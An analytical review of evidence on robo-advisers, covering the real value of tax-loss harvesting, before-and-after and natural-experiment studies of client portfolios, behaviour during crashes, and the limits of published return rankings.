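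The gain from tax-loss harvesting also depends on the market's path. *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss-Harvesting Alpha (Summary)* (Davis, 2020) reports gains of 2.13% a year in 1926–1949, 0.51% in 1949–1972, 1.08% in 1972–1995 and 0.81% in 1995–2018. The highest figure covers the Great Depression, when there were more losses to harvest than at any other time but few investors had gains to offset, a problem Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge.

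Their simulation also sold individual stocks, while a standard robo-adviser portfolio holds funds. An index fund that has risen has no loss to harvest, even if 150 of the companies in it have fallen. Some services therefore offer direct indexing, in which the client owns the companies in an index individually. *Tax-Loss Harvesting* (2021), a journal article by the Vanguard team, found that this produced 80% more losses than funds over 38 years. The extra losses benefit only investors who can use them to reduce their taxes.

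### How much depends on the investor

Khang and colleagues simulated harvesting with a US stock index fund from 2000 to 2019 for 3,360 kinds of investor, who differed in their deposits, tax rates, available gains and how much they sold at the end. The results ranged from a loss of 0.20% a year to a gain of 2.20%. Some of these investors are unrealistic, such as those who save tax at 48% and later pay 0%, so the top of the range means little.

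One of the more plausible hypothetical investors saved tax at 37% on harvested losses and would pay 23.8% on gains from a final sale. Harvesting added 0.85% a year when this investor had plenty of gains to offset and made no final sale, but 0.09% when the investor could use only the $3,000 annual deduction and sold everything at the end. The period was also favorable for harvesting, because someone who invested at the start of 2000 could harvest large losses almost at once. The benefit was much lower for 15-year periods that began between 1982 and 1993.

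Few households have many gains to offset. In a 2016 US survey that Khang and colleagues analysed, 57% of the wealthiest 2% realised capital gains that year, compared with 13% of households between the 75th and 90th percentiles of wealth and 4% of those between the 50th and 75th.

The $3,000 limit on deducting losses from ordinary income matters less for small accounts. The simulated investors put in $500,000 each, so the deduction was small by comparison. If a $20,000 account produces $1,000 of losses in a year, the owner can deduct all of it from wages, which saves tax at the higher ordinary income rate. The limit starts to matter as the account grows, or if the investor has large losses elsewhere.

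In *Tax-loss harvesting*, Paradise, Khang and Dickson (2024) updated the work with returns from 1982 to March 2023 and compared an investor with good habits to one with bad habits. The first checked for losses daily, owned 400 individual stocks, made deposits every quarter and reinvested all the tax savings. The second checked quarterly, owned a single fund, made no deposits and reinvested half the savings. The table shows the median gain per year over 15 years.

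| Household wealth | Tax rate on income / long-term gains | Good habits | Bad habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th to 90th percentile | 22% / 15% | 0.47% | 0.04% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 24% / 15% | 0.65% | 0.05% |
| 95th to 98th percentile | 41.3% / 24.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Top 2% | 48.3% / 31.3% | 1.27% | 0.13% |

The two wealthiest groups pay California taxes in this simulation, which raises their gains from harvesting. Most robo-adviser customers would fall between the two columns, since their service checks for losses daily but usually holds funds. Vanguard sells its own harvesting service, so it has no obvious reason to understate the gains.

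These percentages apply only to stocks in taxable accounts. For the first group, Paradise and colleagues assume that such stocks make up a quarter of the household's investments, so even with good habits the gain is 0.12% of the whole portfolio. Robo-advisers charge their fee on everything they manage, including bonds and retirement accounts that offer little or nothing to harvest.

Tax rates and whether investors reinvested their tax savings were the two most important influences on the result. A robo-adviser can't reinvest these savings itself, because the client receives them as a smaller tax bill or a larger refund. A client who spends the refund loses most of the long-term benefit.

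### Why the benefit fades

Harvesting gets harder as a portfolio ages. Each harvest lowers the recorded purchase price, and markets usually rise, so eventually only a severe crash would push the holdings below that price. *Beyond Direct Indexing* (2023) cites estimates by Roni Israelov and Jason Lu that harvesting a portfolio of individual stocks yields net losses of about 13% of its value in the first year and less each year after that.

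Deposits slow this decline because the newest purchases are the most likely to show a loss. Someone who put all their money into a US index fund in March 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, had few chances to harvest over the next ten years. An investor who kept adding money could have harvested losses on some of the later purchases during each dip. But Wealthfront notes that deposits less than 30 days apart can limit harvesting, because each one may turn part of a sale into a wash sale.

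The decline is visible in Wealthfront's own records. The table gives the losses Wealthfront harvested in 2025, as a share of the portfolio, for clients with its most common risk score. The last column is the calculated immediate tax saving on a $20,000 account if the client deducted those losses from wages taxed at 22%.

| Year the client started | Losses harvested in 2025 | Tax saved on $20,000 |
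|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.41% | $18 |
| 2016 | 0.60% | $26 |
| 2019 | 0.86% | $38 |
| 2022 | 1.16% | $51 |
| 2023 | 2.03% | $89 |
| 2024 | 3.71% | $163 |
| 2025 | 7.86% | $346 |

This account costs $50 a year. In 2025, harvesting would not have covered that fee for clients who joined before 2022, even ignoring the tax due later. Clients who joined in 2025 did unusually well because markets fell sharply that April. At a 15% rate, about $236 of their $346 would go to extra tax when they sold.

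### What robo-advisers advertise

Wealthfront's white paper estimates a much larger benefit. It calculates that the median client's tax savings are 4.2 times the fee, or about 1.05% a year, and that almost 95% of clients who used the feature for at least a year saved more than they paid. In a review of its 2025 results, Wealthfront puts clients' total savings since the feature's launch at $1.25 billion.

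These figures are each client's total harvested losses multiplied by their estimated tax rate. They assume that clients have enough gains to use every loss, which Wealthfront acknowledges may not be true. They also leave out the extra tax that clients will owe when they sell. For a client who saves tax at 24% now and pays it at 15% later, subtracting that tax reduces the benefit from 4.2 times the fee to about 1.6 times, before any return on the reinvested savings. Harvesting saves the most tax in a client's first years, so the median depends partly on how many clients joined recently.

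The white paper counts the later tax in a separate example. A client with $100,000 harvests $4,500 of losses and saves $925 in tax. The later tax is $675, but Wealthfront assumes the client will not pay it for 20 years and discounts it at 8% a year, to $145. The benefit is $780, or 0.78% of the portfolio. This discounting is reasonable for a client who invests the whole $925 and earns 8%. If the client spends the $925, the saving exceeds the later tax by only $250, which equals one year's fee.

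Betterment makes a more modest claim, that likely tax savings covered the taxable-account fee for 66% of customers who used harvesting between 2022 and 2025. Betterment also assumes that clients could use all their losses, and it too leaves out the later tax. The gap between 66% and 95% doesn't prove that Wealthfront is better at harvesting, because the periods and fees differ. Betterment (2026) charges $5 a month on balances under $24,000 unless the client deposits at least $200 a month. On a $5,000 account that is 1.2% a year, which harvesting would rarely cover for long.

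Both companies check for losses every day. Wealthfront presents this as a major advantage over the traditional December review, citing the meaningful losses it harvests in every month of the year. That is a good reason not to wait until December, but monthly checks might do nearly as well. Accounting Today's *Selling losing stocks for a tax boost?* describes simulations by Israelov and Lu, covering 1,500 securities over 20 years, in which daily harvesting had "virtually no advantages" over monthly harvesting. They tested individual stocks, so the result may not carry over exactly to funds.

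### What to ask before switching it on

Investors gain most from tax-loss harvesting if they have high tax rates, regular taxable gains and new money to invest, and plan to hold the portfolio for decades or leave it to their heirs. Someone expecting one very large gain can also benefit. Paradise and colleagues simulated a business owner who harvested losses for five years before selling the business, and the accumulated losses raised the portfolio's return by about half a percentage point a year after the sale. A middle-income saver with a new taxable account can expect a modest benefit that shrinks with time. People who have low tax rates or need the money soon are usually better off without it.

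An adviser therefore needs to ask about more than risk tolerance:

- What rate does the client pay on long-term gains now, and is it likely to rise? At 0%, harvesting is usually a mistake.
- What gains has the client made elsewhere, and are there unused losses from earlier years? A client with a large stock of old losses gets no immediate benefit from new ones.
- When will the client need the money? Betterment suggests switching the feature off at least 12 months before a large withdrawal.
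- Will the client invest the tax saving or spend it?
- Which funds do the client and their spouse buy in other accounts, including through automatic dividend reinvestment?

Robo-advisers already collect some of this information. Wealthfront estimates tax rates from a client's income, marital status and state, and Betterment also uses the number of dependents. Neither estimate accounts for gains the client made at another firm. Betterment warns in its disclosure that harvesting is unsuitable for several of the groups described here, but makes the client "solely responsible" for deciding whether to use it. This leaves the hardest part of the judgment to customers who may have chosen an automatic service to avoid such decisions.

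## Before-and-after studies of robo-adviser customers

A before-and-after study uses account records to compare each client's portfolio before and after joining a robo-adviser. This cancels out anything about the client that stays the same, such as a lifelong dislike of risk.

A before-and-after comparison of robo-adviser customers includes the effects of anything else that changed around the time they joined. Suppose a client had 40% of her portfolio in stocks before joining and 55% a year later. If similar investors who never joined went from 40% to 45% because share prices rose, the researcher can subtract those 5 percentage points, leaving 10. But perhaps she joined because she had just paid off her mortgage and felt ready to take more risk. She might then have bought more stocks anyway, so the service may not have caused all of the remaining increase. To reduce this selection effect,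 researchers look for something outside the client's control that influenced when people joined, such as a phone call or a marketing letter.

A customer who moves from 40% to 55% in stocks has a higher expected return because she is taking more risk. At a 5% excess return on stocks, the move adds 0.75 percentage points a year, whether or not the advice was good.

### A portfolio optimiser in India

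*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) uses data from an Indian brokerage to study a tool the brokerage launched in July 2015. The 2018 working paper by D'Acunto and colleagues gives the detailed figures, which run to early 2017.

The tool loaded the client's current shares and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. It could add up to 15 widely traded shares that the brokerage had picked, and the client could place all the trades with one click. Unlike a typical robo-adviser, it dealt only in individual shares and took no further action until the client ran it again, and the median user ran it once.

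About 12,700 of the brokerage's clients used the tool. At the start of 2016, their accounts were worth 1.1 million rupees on average, compared with 430,000 for non-users. Users also traded about 50% more often than non-users.

D'Acunto and colleagues compared the month before each client first used the tool with the month after. The average user ended up with only 0.16 more stocks, but the change depended heavily on how many they already held. Clients who started with one or two stocks roughly doubled their number of holdings on average. Their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who already had more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. Their returns did not improve, but they traded more and accounted for most of the 15% rise in the average user's monthly trading fees.

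Only about 38% of the clients with one or two stocks held more stocks a month later, and more than half held the same number.

Users also made some common trading mistakes less often. Investors tend to sell winning shares too readily and hold on to losing ones, which economists call the disposition effect. Before using the tool, clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell a winner than a loser, and this gap shrank by about 0.6 points afterwards. Part of the improvement may be automatic, since the software's own trades don't show this bias.

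To deal with the selection effect, D'Acunto and colleagues used the brokerage's phone records. On certain days, its human advisers called clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day. Whether someone answers is mostly chance, so the two groups should be similar.

In this comparison, the least diversified clients still bought more stocks and the disposition effect still shrank, but the estimated reduction in volatility fell to nearly zero, although the estimate was imprecise with only 509 clients. Returns improved by 3.1 percentage points relative to the market in a single month. Diversification does not raise expected returns, so an effect this large probably reflects luck or the tool's preference for shares that had recently done well.

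The first group in this test leaves out clients who answered the phone but declined to use the tool, so it still includes only people who chose to use it. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem.

### Vanguard's hybrid service

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which was much closer to what most people mean by a robo-adviser. It was the largest robo-adviser in the world in 2019, with $115 billion under management. Software assigned each client to one of five investment paths, and a human adviser explained the plan. The service then traded automatically and checked the portfolio every quarter.

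The study follows 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard accounts, joined the robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. They were older and richer than the customers robo-advisers usually advertise to, with a median age of 65 and a median portfolio of about $408,000. The table shows the average client's holdings.

| | One month before joining | Six months after |
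|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds, as a share of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
| International funds, as a share of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Most of the changes match standard advice. Clients moved into index funds and reduced their home bias, the tendency to invest too much in one's own country. The fall in cash overstates the change for a typical client, because the median client had only 4% in cash before joining, while one in ten had more than two-thirds. Some clients also sold investments in the months before they joined, so they held more cash than normal in the last month.

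Rossi and Utkus count lower fund fees among the benefits, but the service charged 0.30% a year on portfolios under $5 million, which raised the average client's total cost from 0.23% to about 0.40%. That is about $700 more a year for the median portfolio.

#### Did risk-adjusted returns improve?

Rossi and Utkus calculated expected returns from a model instead of using the returns clients actually earned, so that the service would not get credit for a rising market. They estimated how strongly each investment had moved with world stock markets since 1990 and multiplied this by the average excess return of world stocks, 5.3% a year. In this model, a client who just swaps cash for a world index fund gets a higher expected return but proportionally higher risk, so the Sharpe ratio does not rise.

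The expected excess return fell slightly after clients joined, from 3.22% to 3.03% a year. Volatility fell much more, from 9.3% to 7.8%, partly because idiosyncratic risk fell by more than a quarter. The average Sharpe ratio rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382. When Rossi and Utkus used US stocks as the benchmark instead, it rose 12%.

However, the model does not account for fees. A rough correction is to subtract each group's average costs from its expected return and divide by its average volatility. Calculated this way, the gain in the Sharpe ratio is about 12% before fees and less than 5% after. The service probably still improved the average portfolio, but much of the benefit went to Vanguard in fees.

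#### Who gained most

The gains also varied widely among clients. At the 5th percentile of clients, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.078 before joining to 0.314 afterwards, while at the 95th percentile it rose from 0.404 to 0.424. In a machine-learning analysis of 14 client characteristics, the share of stocks before joining mattered far more than any other. The gain was largest for clients with no stocks, shrank rapidly as the share approached 10%, and varied little above that. Clients with few international or index funds also gained more than average.

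This result depends on the measure of performance. In the 2020 version of the study, Rossi and Utkus compared clients' actual returns with the US market and found that people with more stocks gained more. The later method is better because it depends less on market performance in those few years, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely on any single account of who benefits.

The 2020 version also shows that the service raised the equity share of clients under 40 by almost 15 percentage points and cut that of clients over 60 by about 12. Life-cycle theory, the economic account of how saving and risk should change with age, usually supports such adjustments.

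#### Who joined and who left

Of about 319,000 people who considered the service, 31% joined. People with expensive funds, volatile portfolios and poor recent returns were more likely to join. Rossi and Utkus conclude that those who signed up were the people who needed the service most. But these people may have been about to reorganise their finances anyway.

Rossi and Utkus describe their results as "descriptive rather than causal," but they argue that selection can't explain most of the portfolio changes. They point out that clients did not know the algorithm in advance, the changes took only a month or two, and people with very different portfolios ended up with similar ones. This argument is convincing for the holdings, but we know less about what these clients would have done without the service. Some might have bought a cheap index fund and saved the 0.30% fee.

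Among clients with less than $500,000 in the service, 76% were still using it after four years, compared with 83% of those with $500,000 to $1 million and almost 90% of those with $1 million to $5 million. Clients in the lowest group had no dedicated human adviser, and most spoke to an adviser only in the month they joined. Within each level of service, those with more money were more likely to leave, which suggests that human contact helped to keep clients. Clients who had paid high fund fees before joining were slightly less likely to leave, and those who already held more stocks were more likely to.

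Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on Vanguard's website, a saving that Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450. Their estimate assumes that clients still worked and earned about $72 an hour, which is doubtful because their median age was 65.

Both authors had ties to Vanguard. Utkus worked there as a researcher until he retired in 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant, which gave him access to the data.

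### A German bank's robo-adviser

*Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an online bank that launched a robo-adviser in May 2014. By October 2017, 11,145 people had joined, of whom 4,488 were existing clients with an investment history at the bank. The paper is still a draft, and several of the analyses it describes have not yet been done.

Clients told the service how much they wanted to invest, for how long and at what level of risk, and it recommended a mix of assets. For example, someone investing €5,000 for at least five years at medium risk would get half stocks and half bonds. Clients then had to choose index funds, active funds or both, with no default. This may be why index funds made up only 35% of the average portfolio after clients joined, compared with 81% of fund holdings at Vanguard.

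Loos and colleagues measured concentration as the sum of the squared portfolio weights. Five equal shareholdings score 20%, close to the average before clients joined. The researchers treated each fund as 50 equal holdings, so a portfolio with a single fund scores 2%. The table gives the average change after joining, in percentage points, adjusted for market-wide trends and fixed differences between clients.

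| | Previously invested alone | Previously had a human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks and other risky assets | +9.7 | +5.2 |
| Concentration score | −12.0 | −2.6 |
| Share of stocks from Germany | −10.4 | −4.2 |
| Share in index funds | +21.2 | +4.7 |

People who had invested alone changed their portfolios much more than those who had used a human adviser, whose portfolios were already better diversified and so needed less change. This fits the pattern at Vanguard and in India.

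Across all existing clients, the average share in risky assets rose by 9.5 percentage points from 44.6%. If risky assets earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe ones, this adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to the expected return, but only because clients bear more risk. Loos and colleagues do not report returns, so they avoid mistaking this gain for skill. They also can't tell whether the extra risk was suitable. It could be an improvement for a 30-year-old saving for a pension and a mistake for someone about to buy a house.

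There is less evidence on costs. The paper's abstract mentions lower investment fees, but the results tables contain no estimate of them. Clients traded more after joining, mainly because they bought more, and much of that buying was regular saving. The researchers still plan to check whether trading costs offset some of the benefits.

#### The marketing campaigns

The bank advertised its robo-adviser in waves and chose at random which clients to contact when. Clients who joined after a campaign increased their risky assets by 11.4 points, compared with 7.9 for those who joined without prompting. If people had joined mainly because they had already decided to change their investments, the unprompted clients should have changed more. Clients who joined within 30 days of a message also changed at least as much as those who took longer.

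This is reassuring, but the clients who responded still chose to do so, and Loos and colleagues call the evidence limited. The bank's records could support a much stronger test, because in 2014 and 2015 it contacted over 106,000 clients and left out about 7,000 at random. Comparing all clients in the two groups, whether or not they joined, would remove almost all of the selection effect. Loos and colleagues list this as future work. In an earlier analysis in Germany, Scheurle (2016) found that invitations to use robo-advice made clients more likely to own any stocks.

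#### Do clients learn from the robo-adviser?

Many clients keep some money outside the service and might copy its approach there. Loos and colleagues found only small changes in these other investments, such as a 1.3-point rise in index funds, and home bias got slightly worse.

*The Effects of Robo-Advisers on Stock Market Participation and Household Investment Behavior* (Skiera, 2021) compared robo-adviser users with other customers of a bank that began offering one of Germany's largest robo-advisers in 2017. It found no sign that existing investors learned from the robo-adviser. They mostly put in little more than the minimum and went on trading as before with the rest of their money.

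The more important effect was on people who had not invested before, who made up 35% of the robo-adviser's users, compared with 5% of the comparison group. Skiera argues that they would have stayed out of the market otherwise, but some may have had investments at other banks or been about to start anyway. Natural experiments can give a better answer. *Robo advisors and access to wealth management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) uses one in which a US robo-adviser lowered its minimum balance.

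### What happens when markets fall

None of the studies above covers a crash like those of 2008 or 2020, when the temptation to sell is strongest. In *Judge me on my losers*, Liu, Yang and Wen (2023) examined the crash of early 2020 using daily records from an online investment platform. They matched robo-adviser users with similar non-users and found that the users lost significantly less. The advantage came from the money the robo-adviser managed, which it had moved into less risky funds, and not from the users' own decisions. The human investors mostly left their portfolios alone. In normal markets, the two groups earned similar returns.

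This result is easy to overinterpret because reducing risk during a crash, the opposite of ordinary rebalancing, can leave investors worse off when the market recovers. For example, a $100 portfolio might have $60 in stocks. Stocks fall 15%, and the software cuts their share to 30% of the portfolio. When stocks reach 30% below their starting price, the portfolio is worth about $86, compared with $82 if the software had not traded. But if stocks then return to their starting price with no more trades, the portfolio ends at about $96 instead of $100. In 2020, the US market was back at its previous peak by August. A fair assessment of this strategy would have to include both the crash and the recovery.

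Portfolios can also contain unexpected risks. In the first quarter of 2020, the stocks in a Morgan Stanley portfolio designed to protect against inflation lost 28%, largely because an energy fund fell 59% (Financial Advisor's *The tumultuous first quarter weighed on roboadvisor portfolios too*). The bonds in Wells Fargo's portfolio lost 3.7%, partly because a third of them were high-yield or emerging-market bonds.

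When a service leaves the final decision to clients, they may not follow its advice. *Do robots make us better investors?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that investors who received rebalancing alerts were significantly less likely to follow them when share prices were falling.

### Published return comparisons

Someone choosing a robo-adviser is more likely to see a ranking of returns than any of these studies. The best-known ranking is The Robo Report from Condor Capital, a US wealth manager that opens real accounts with robo-advisers and tracks the results. According to InvestmentNews' *When it comes to investment returns, not all robos measure up*, Condor's president answered every service's questions as the same imaginary client, with a moderate risk tolerance and 20 to 30 years until retirement, and aimed for about 60% stocks and 40% bonds each time. Returns at the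 eight services with 2016 results still ranged from 5.55% at Vanguard to 10.75% at Schwab.

Schwab's earlier first-place ranking does not show that it was a better adviser. The Robo Report criticised one of Schwab's portfolios for underperforming in early 2020. Schwab came first again for the year to March 2026 because it had 49% of the portfolio in international stocks when these were beating the US market (Condor Capital's *The Robo Report (R) Edition 39 Covering the First Quarter of 2026* (2026)).

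In other rankings, the leading services were also those that held more of the assets that had just done well. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront tops ranking of robos amid 2022 volatility* (2022) attributes Wealthfront's strong 2022 results to its 10% holding in energy and its municipal bonds. Condor Capital's *2024Q1 Robo Report* (2024) shows that services with a lot of large US growth companies led over the year to March 2024, and ThinkAdvisor's *10 top performing robo advisors q3 2025* (2025) reports that similar portfolios were ahead again in 2025.

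The Robo Report subtracts fees and compares each portfolio with a benchmark, which is better than ranking raw returns. But even its seven-year results to September 2024 are hard to separate from a long boom in large US stocks. Skiera did not compare returns, because two years of data would mostly reflect which types of investment had done well.

A few years of returns provide little evidence of which robo-adviser is better. Suppose one robo-adviser returns an average of 0.5 percentage points a year more than another over the long run, but their portfolios differ enough that the yearly gap typically varies by 4 points in either direction. After three years, the margin of error on the average gap is about 4.5 points, nine times the real difference. Detecting the better service with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 250 years of returns. By contrast, a client can find a 0.5-point difference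 in fees on the price list before signing up.

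## Natural experiments on access, control and human support

The before-and-after studies could not fully remove the selection effect, because account records don't show why someone decided to join. An outside change, such as a lower minimum deposit, gives stronger evidence because it lets more people join without making them any more motivated to sort out their money.

When an adviser lowers its minimum investment, researchers can compare sign-ups by small savers with sign-ups by wealthy people, who could always afford the minimum. This assumes that sign-ups in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers check by looking at the months before the change. The comparison can show how the lower minimum affects who joins, but researchers need other evidence to find out what the service does for the people who join.

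### Who joined when the minimum fell

Reher and Sokolinski studied Wealthfront, which cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500 without warning on July 7, 2015. About 37% of US households had less than $5,000 in liquid assets (cash, savings, funds, shares and retirement accounts). Wealthfront's automated service had no human adviser and was free for accounts under $10,000.

Reher and Sokolinski used weekly deposit records for 9,702 customers from December 2014 to February 2016. They compared people with liquid assets of $1,000 to $42,000, the second and third fifths of US households, with wealthier people, for whom the old minimum was rarely an obstacle. The middle group made up about 15% of customers who joined before the minimum was cut and 31% of those who joined after. They estimate that the cut doubled the number of customers in this group and raised the total number of customers by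 13%. The two groups' sign-up rates moved together until June 2015 and diverged in July.

More than half of the middle group's earlier customers had opened their accounts with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to invest less. This clustering disappeared after the cut. Wealthfront was also running a television campaign at the time, but it spent more in wealthier areas, and the middle group's response was no stronger where the company advertised more. The competitors Betterment and Personal Capital kept growing at about the same rate, so Wealthfront probably didn't take many of its new customers from them.

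By the end of February 2016, 98% of the new customers still had their accounts and 71% had added money. But the lower minimum made no difference to the poorest fifth of households, who had less than $1,000. The $500 minimum was still more than half of everything they had, and most of them need an emergency fund more than a portfolio.

### How much the new customers gained

The deposit records don't show how these customers would have invested otherwise. Reher and Sokolinski therefore compared 1,913 self-managed portfolios, which people had linked to Wealthfront's free online analysis tool, with the portfolio Wealthfront would have given each person. Since 45% of these people never joined Wealthfront, the sample isn't limited to those who wanted to hand over control.

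Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher than the portfolios people had chosen, and a Sharpe ratio about 0.30 higher. Their idiosyncratic volatility was 11 points lower, because most people had chosen individual shares and active funds. The gain in diversification is more reliable than the gain in return, because the extra 2 points come mainly from holding more bonds and more value stocks (shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets). That estimate depends on both returning what they did between 1960 and 2017, a period that includes decades of falling interest rates, which raised bond prices.

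Reher and Sokolinski built a life-cycle model to estimate how much customers gain from these differences. Each simulated person works until 65 with an uncertain income and decides every year how much to save and whether to invest alone or, if they can meet the minimum, through the robo-adviser. In the model, the lower minimum was worth 0.77% of lifetime spending to the average new customer in the middle group, or about $310 a year for someone who spends $40,000. The table shows how the gain varies with the customer and with what they would otherwise have held.

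| New middle-group customers | Gain in lifetime spending |
|---|---|
| All | 0.77% |
| Aged 35 or under | 0.58% |
| Over 55 | 1.68% |
| Liquid assets of $1,000 to $6,000 | 1.21% |
| Liquid assets of $6,000 to $42,000 | 0.52% |
| Would otherwise hold a US stock index fund | 0.72% |
| Would otherwise hold a target-date fund | 0.23% |

Older customers gained most because many would never have saved enough to meet the service's old minimum, whereas younger people would have reached it within a few years.

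The last two rows are the most useful for judging the service. A target-date fund holds stocks and bonds and shifts towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Someone who already owned one gained less than a third as much as the average new customer. The large gain over a stock index fund depends heavily on the model's favourable assumptions about bonds. Without the extra bonds, the average gain falls from 0.77% to 0.20%, and without the better diversification it falls to 0.23%.

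The model also leaves out Social Security and workplace pensions, so its retirees live on their savings alone. This probably makes a good portfolio look more valuable than it is for most households, although Reher and Sokolinski consider the overall effect unclear. The simulated people save much faster than real ones and would soon have met the old minimum anyway, so the model understates the benefit of lowering it.

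The model predicts the mix of customers before and after the minimum was cut quite accurately, which suggests that people joined for the better portfolio, though they would also have joined if they had just believed the advertising. The natural experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a lower minimum brought in less wealthy investors, but the size of their gain is calculated rather than observed.

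### Advice that savers can ignore

Wealthfront's customers hand over control of their portfolios, but Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a service that leaves the decisions to the saver. Many French employees receive part of their pay as a yearly sum to invest in funds their employer has selected. In August 2017, the asset manager Amundi began offering these savers software that proposes a mix of the same funds based on their answers to questions about their finances. If the portfolio later drifts too far from the target, the saver gets an email and has to log in to approve the trades. The service costs roughly €15 a year for an average balance of about €35,000.

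Employers decided whether to offer the service, but employees chose whether to use it. By November 2018, about 647,000 had the option and 14,635 had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière mainly compare the subscribers with people who started signing up and then declined, using records from January 2016 to June 2021. This is better than comparing subscribers with everyone else, but it doesn't remove the selection effect.

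#### Attention and rebalancing

Subscribers logged in about 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of one. Leaving out the month they joined halves the increase.

The evidence on the alerts is stronger because their timing depends on market movements and a formula, not on the saver's mood. Bianchi and Brière worked out when the people who declined would have received alerts. In those months, subscribers were about 30 percentage points more likely to rebalance. Over the weeks around an alert, the equity share of people who had declined moved about 4 points further from its target, while subscribers' moved slightly closer.

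*Robo-Advising for Small Investors* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a stricter test. It compares subscribers whose portfolios had drifted just far enough from their target to trigger an alert with those whose portfolios had drifted slightly less. The alert brought subscribers only about 1.3 points closer to their target. The test provides little evidence about large drifts, where an alert has more to correct.

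Subscribers acted on 44% of alerts overall, but only 22.5% when markets were falling in late 2018 and early 2020. When they rebalanced, they followed the software's suggestion 85% of the time.

#### Equity share and contributions

Subscribers raised their equity share by 3 percentage points, from an average of 22%. The software's scoring rule allows a cleaner test. It scored each saver from 1 to 10 and proposed a riskier portfolio above 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a saver who scored 4.1 got a riskier proposal than an almost identical saver who scored 3.9. In the 2021 version, savers just above a cutoff held about 5 percentage points more in stocks than those just below. Savers acted on the proposals, but this doesn't show that the riskier portfolio suited them.

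The 2021 version also found that subscribers put about €84 a month more into their plans. This could matter more than any change in the portfolio, since €84 a month for 20 years adds up to about €20,000 before returns. However, the data ended only 15 months after launch, and some of the money may have come from savings elsewhere. The 2024 version does not include this estimate.

#### Returns

Bianchi and Brière report that subscribers' returns rose by 2.6 percentage points a year after fees. This is hard to believe as a lasting effect, because holding 3 percentage points more in stocks adds only about 0.15 points a year if stocks earn 5 points more than safe assets.

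The study attributes almost half of the gain to rebalancing, based on a comparison with 1,295 people who declined the service but already held nearly the equity share it proposed. Subscribers' returns rose by 1.2 points a year relative to this group's. In the simulations discussed earlier, rebalancing was worth less than 0.1 points. Between 2017 and 2021, markets fell sharply twice and quickly recovered, which favours investors who buy after a fall.

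Bianchi and Brière argue that luck can't explain the result, because the gain in expected returns was just as large. But they calculated those expected returns from what each type of risk earned in the same months. When they assumed constant expected returns instead, the gain was between 0.5 and 1 point, a more plausible estimate. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, used a shorter period and a different comparison group and reported larger gains of 5.4 points a year in returns and 8.7 points in equity share.

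Savers' returns would have averaged only about 0.05 percentage points a year more if the software had rebalanced automatically after every alert, instead of leaving them in control. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that small errors in the equity share do little harm. But about one in 20 savers missed out on at least 2.9 points a year, while others did better by ignoring the advice.

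The effects on equity share and returns were larger for people with small portfolios in both the 2021 version and Brière and Bianchi (2022), *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*. This result is encouraging for access, although it comes from the versions with the larger estimates.

Brière works for Amundi, which runs the service, supplied the data and benefits commercially from evidence that subscribers save and earn more. The study's disclosure lists no material interest, and an outside organisation confirmed that the calculations can be reproduced. That check rules out simple errors, but it doesn't show which comparison group or measure of returns is best.

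### Clients with a human adviser

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studies a hybrid robo-adviser between 2014 and 2018. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies it as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, whose average effects on portfolios the previous section covered. The service's human advisers explained the software's plan and helped with matters such as taxes and debt.

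When new clients booked an introductory call, the company matched them with an adviser who was free at that time and had room for more clients. Neither side chose the other, so the match was close to random. Clients of different advisers had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns, but differed slightly in age and gender.

The study compares advisers who were better at keeping clients with those who were worse. It can't compare human support with none, because every client had access to a human. For each client, Greig and colleagues rated the adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, so that the client's own decision did not affect the rating. If advisers made no difference, these ratings would not predict who left.

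After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of the others. After a month of losses, the share of clients leaving low-retention advisers rose from 0.45% a month to 0.58%, while the share leaving high-retention advisers stayed at about 0.35%.

#### What the better advisers did

High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers. They initiated most of the extra time when markets were calm, in addition to the company's required check-ins. Low-retention advisers spent more time with clients once markets were falling, but this didn't prevent the extra departures. Their clients also spent more time on the company's website and were more likely to say they were leaving because they disagreed with the investment approach or wanted to manage their own money.

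This pattern suggests that advisers should build clients' confidence before a crash. But although clients were matched with advisers almost at random, the advisers decided how often to call, and those who called more may also have been better at explaining things or more likeable.

#### Did the clients who stayed do better?

Greig and colleagues found that the choice of adviser had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or returns while they were enrolled. Enrolled clients did earn about 0.2 percentage points a month more than investors who managed their own money, but differences between the investors who enrolled and those who didn't could explain much of this gap. The study does not report what clients earned after leaving. Someone who left but kept the same index funds would have saved the 0.30% fee, while someone who moved everything to cash after a market fall could have lost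 far more than that.

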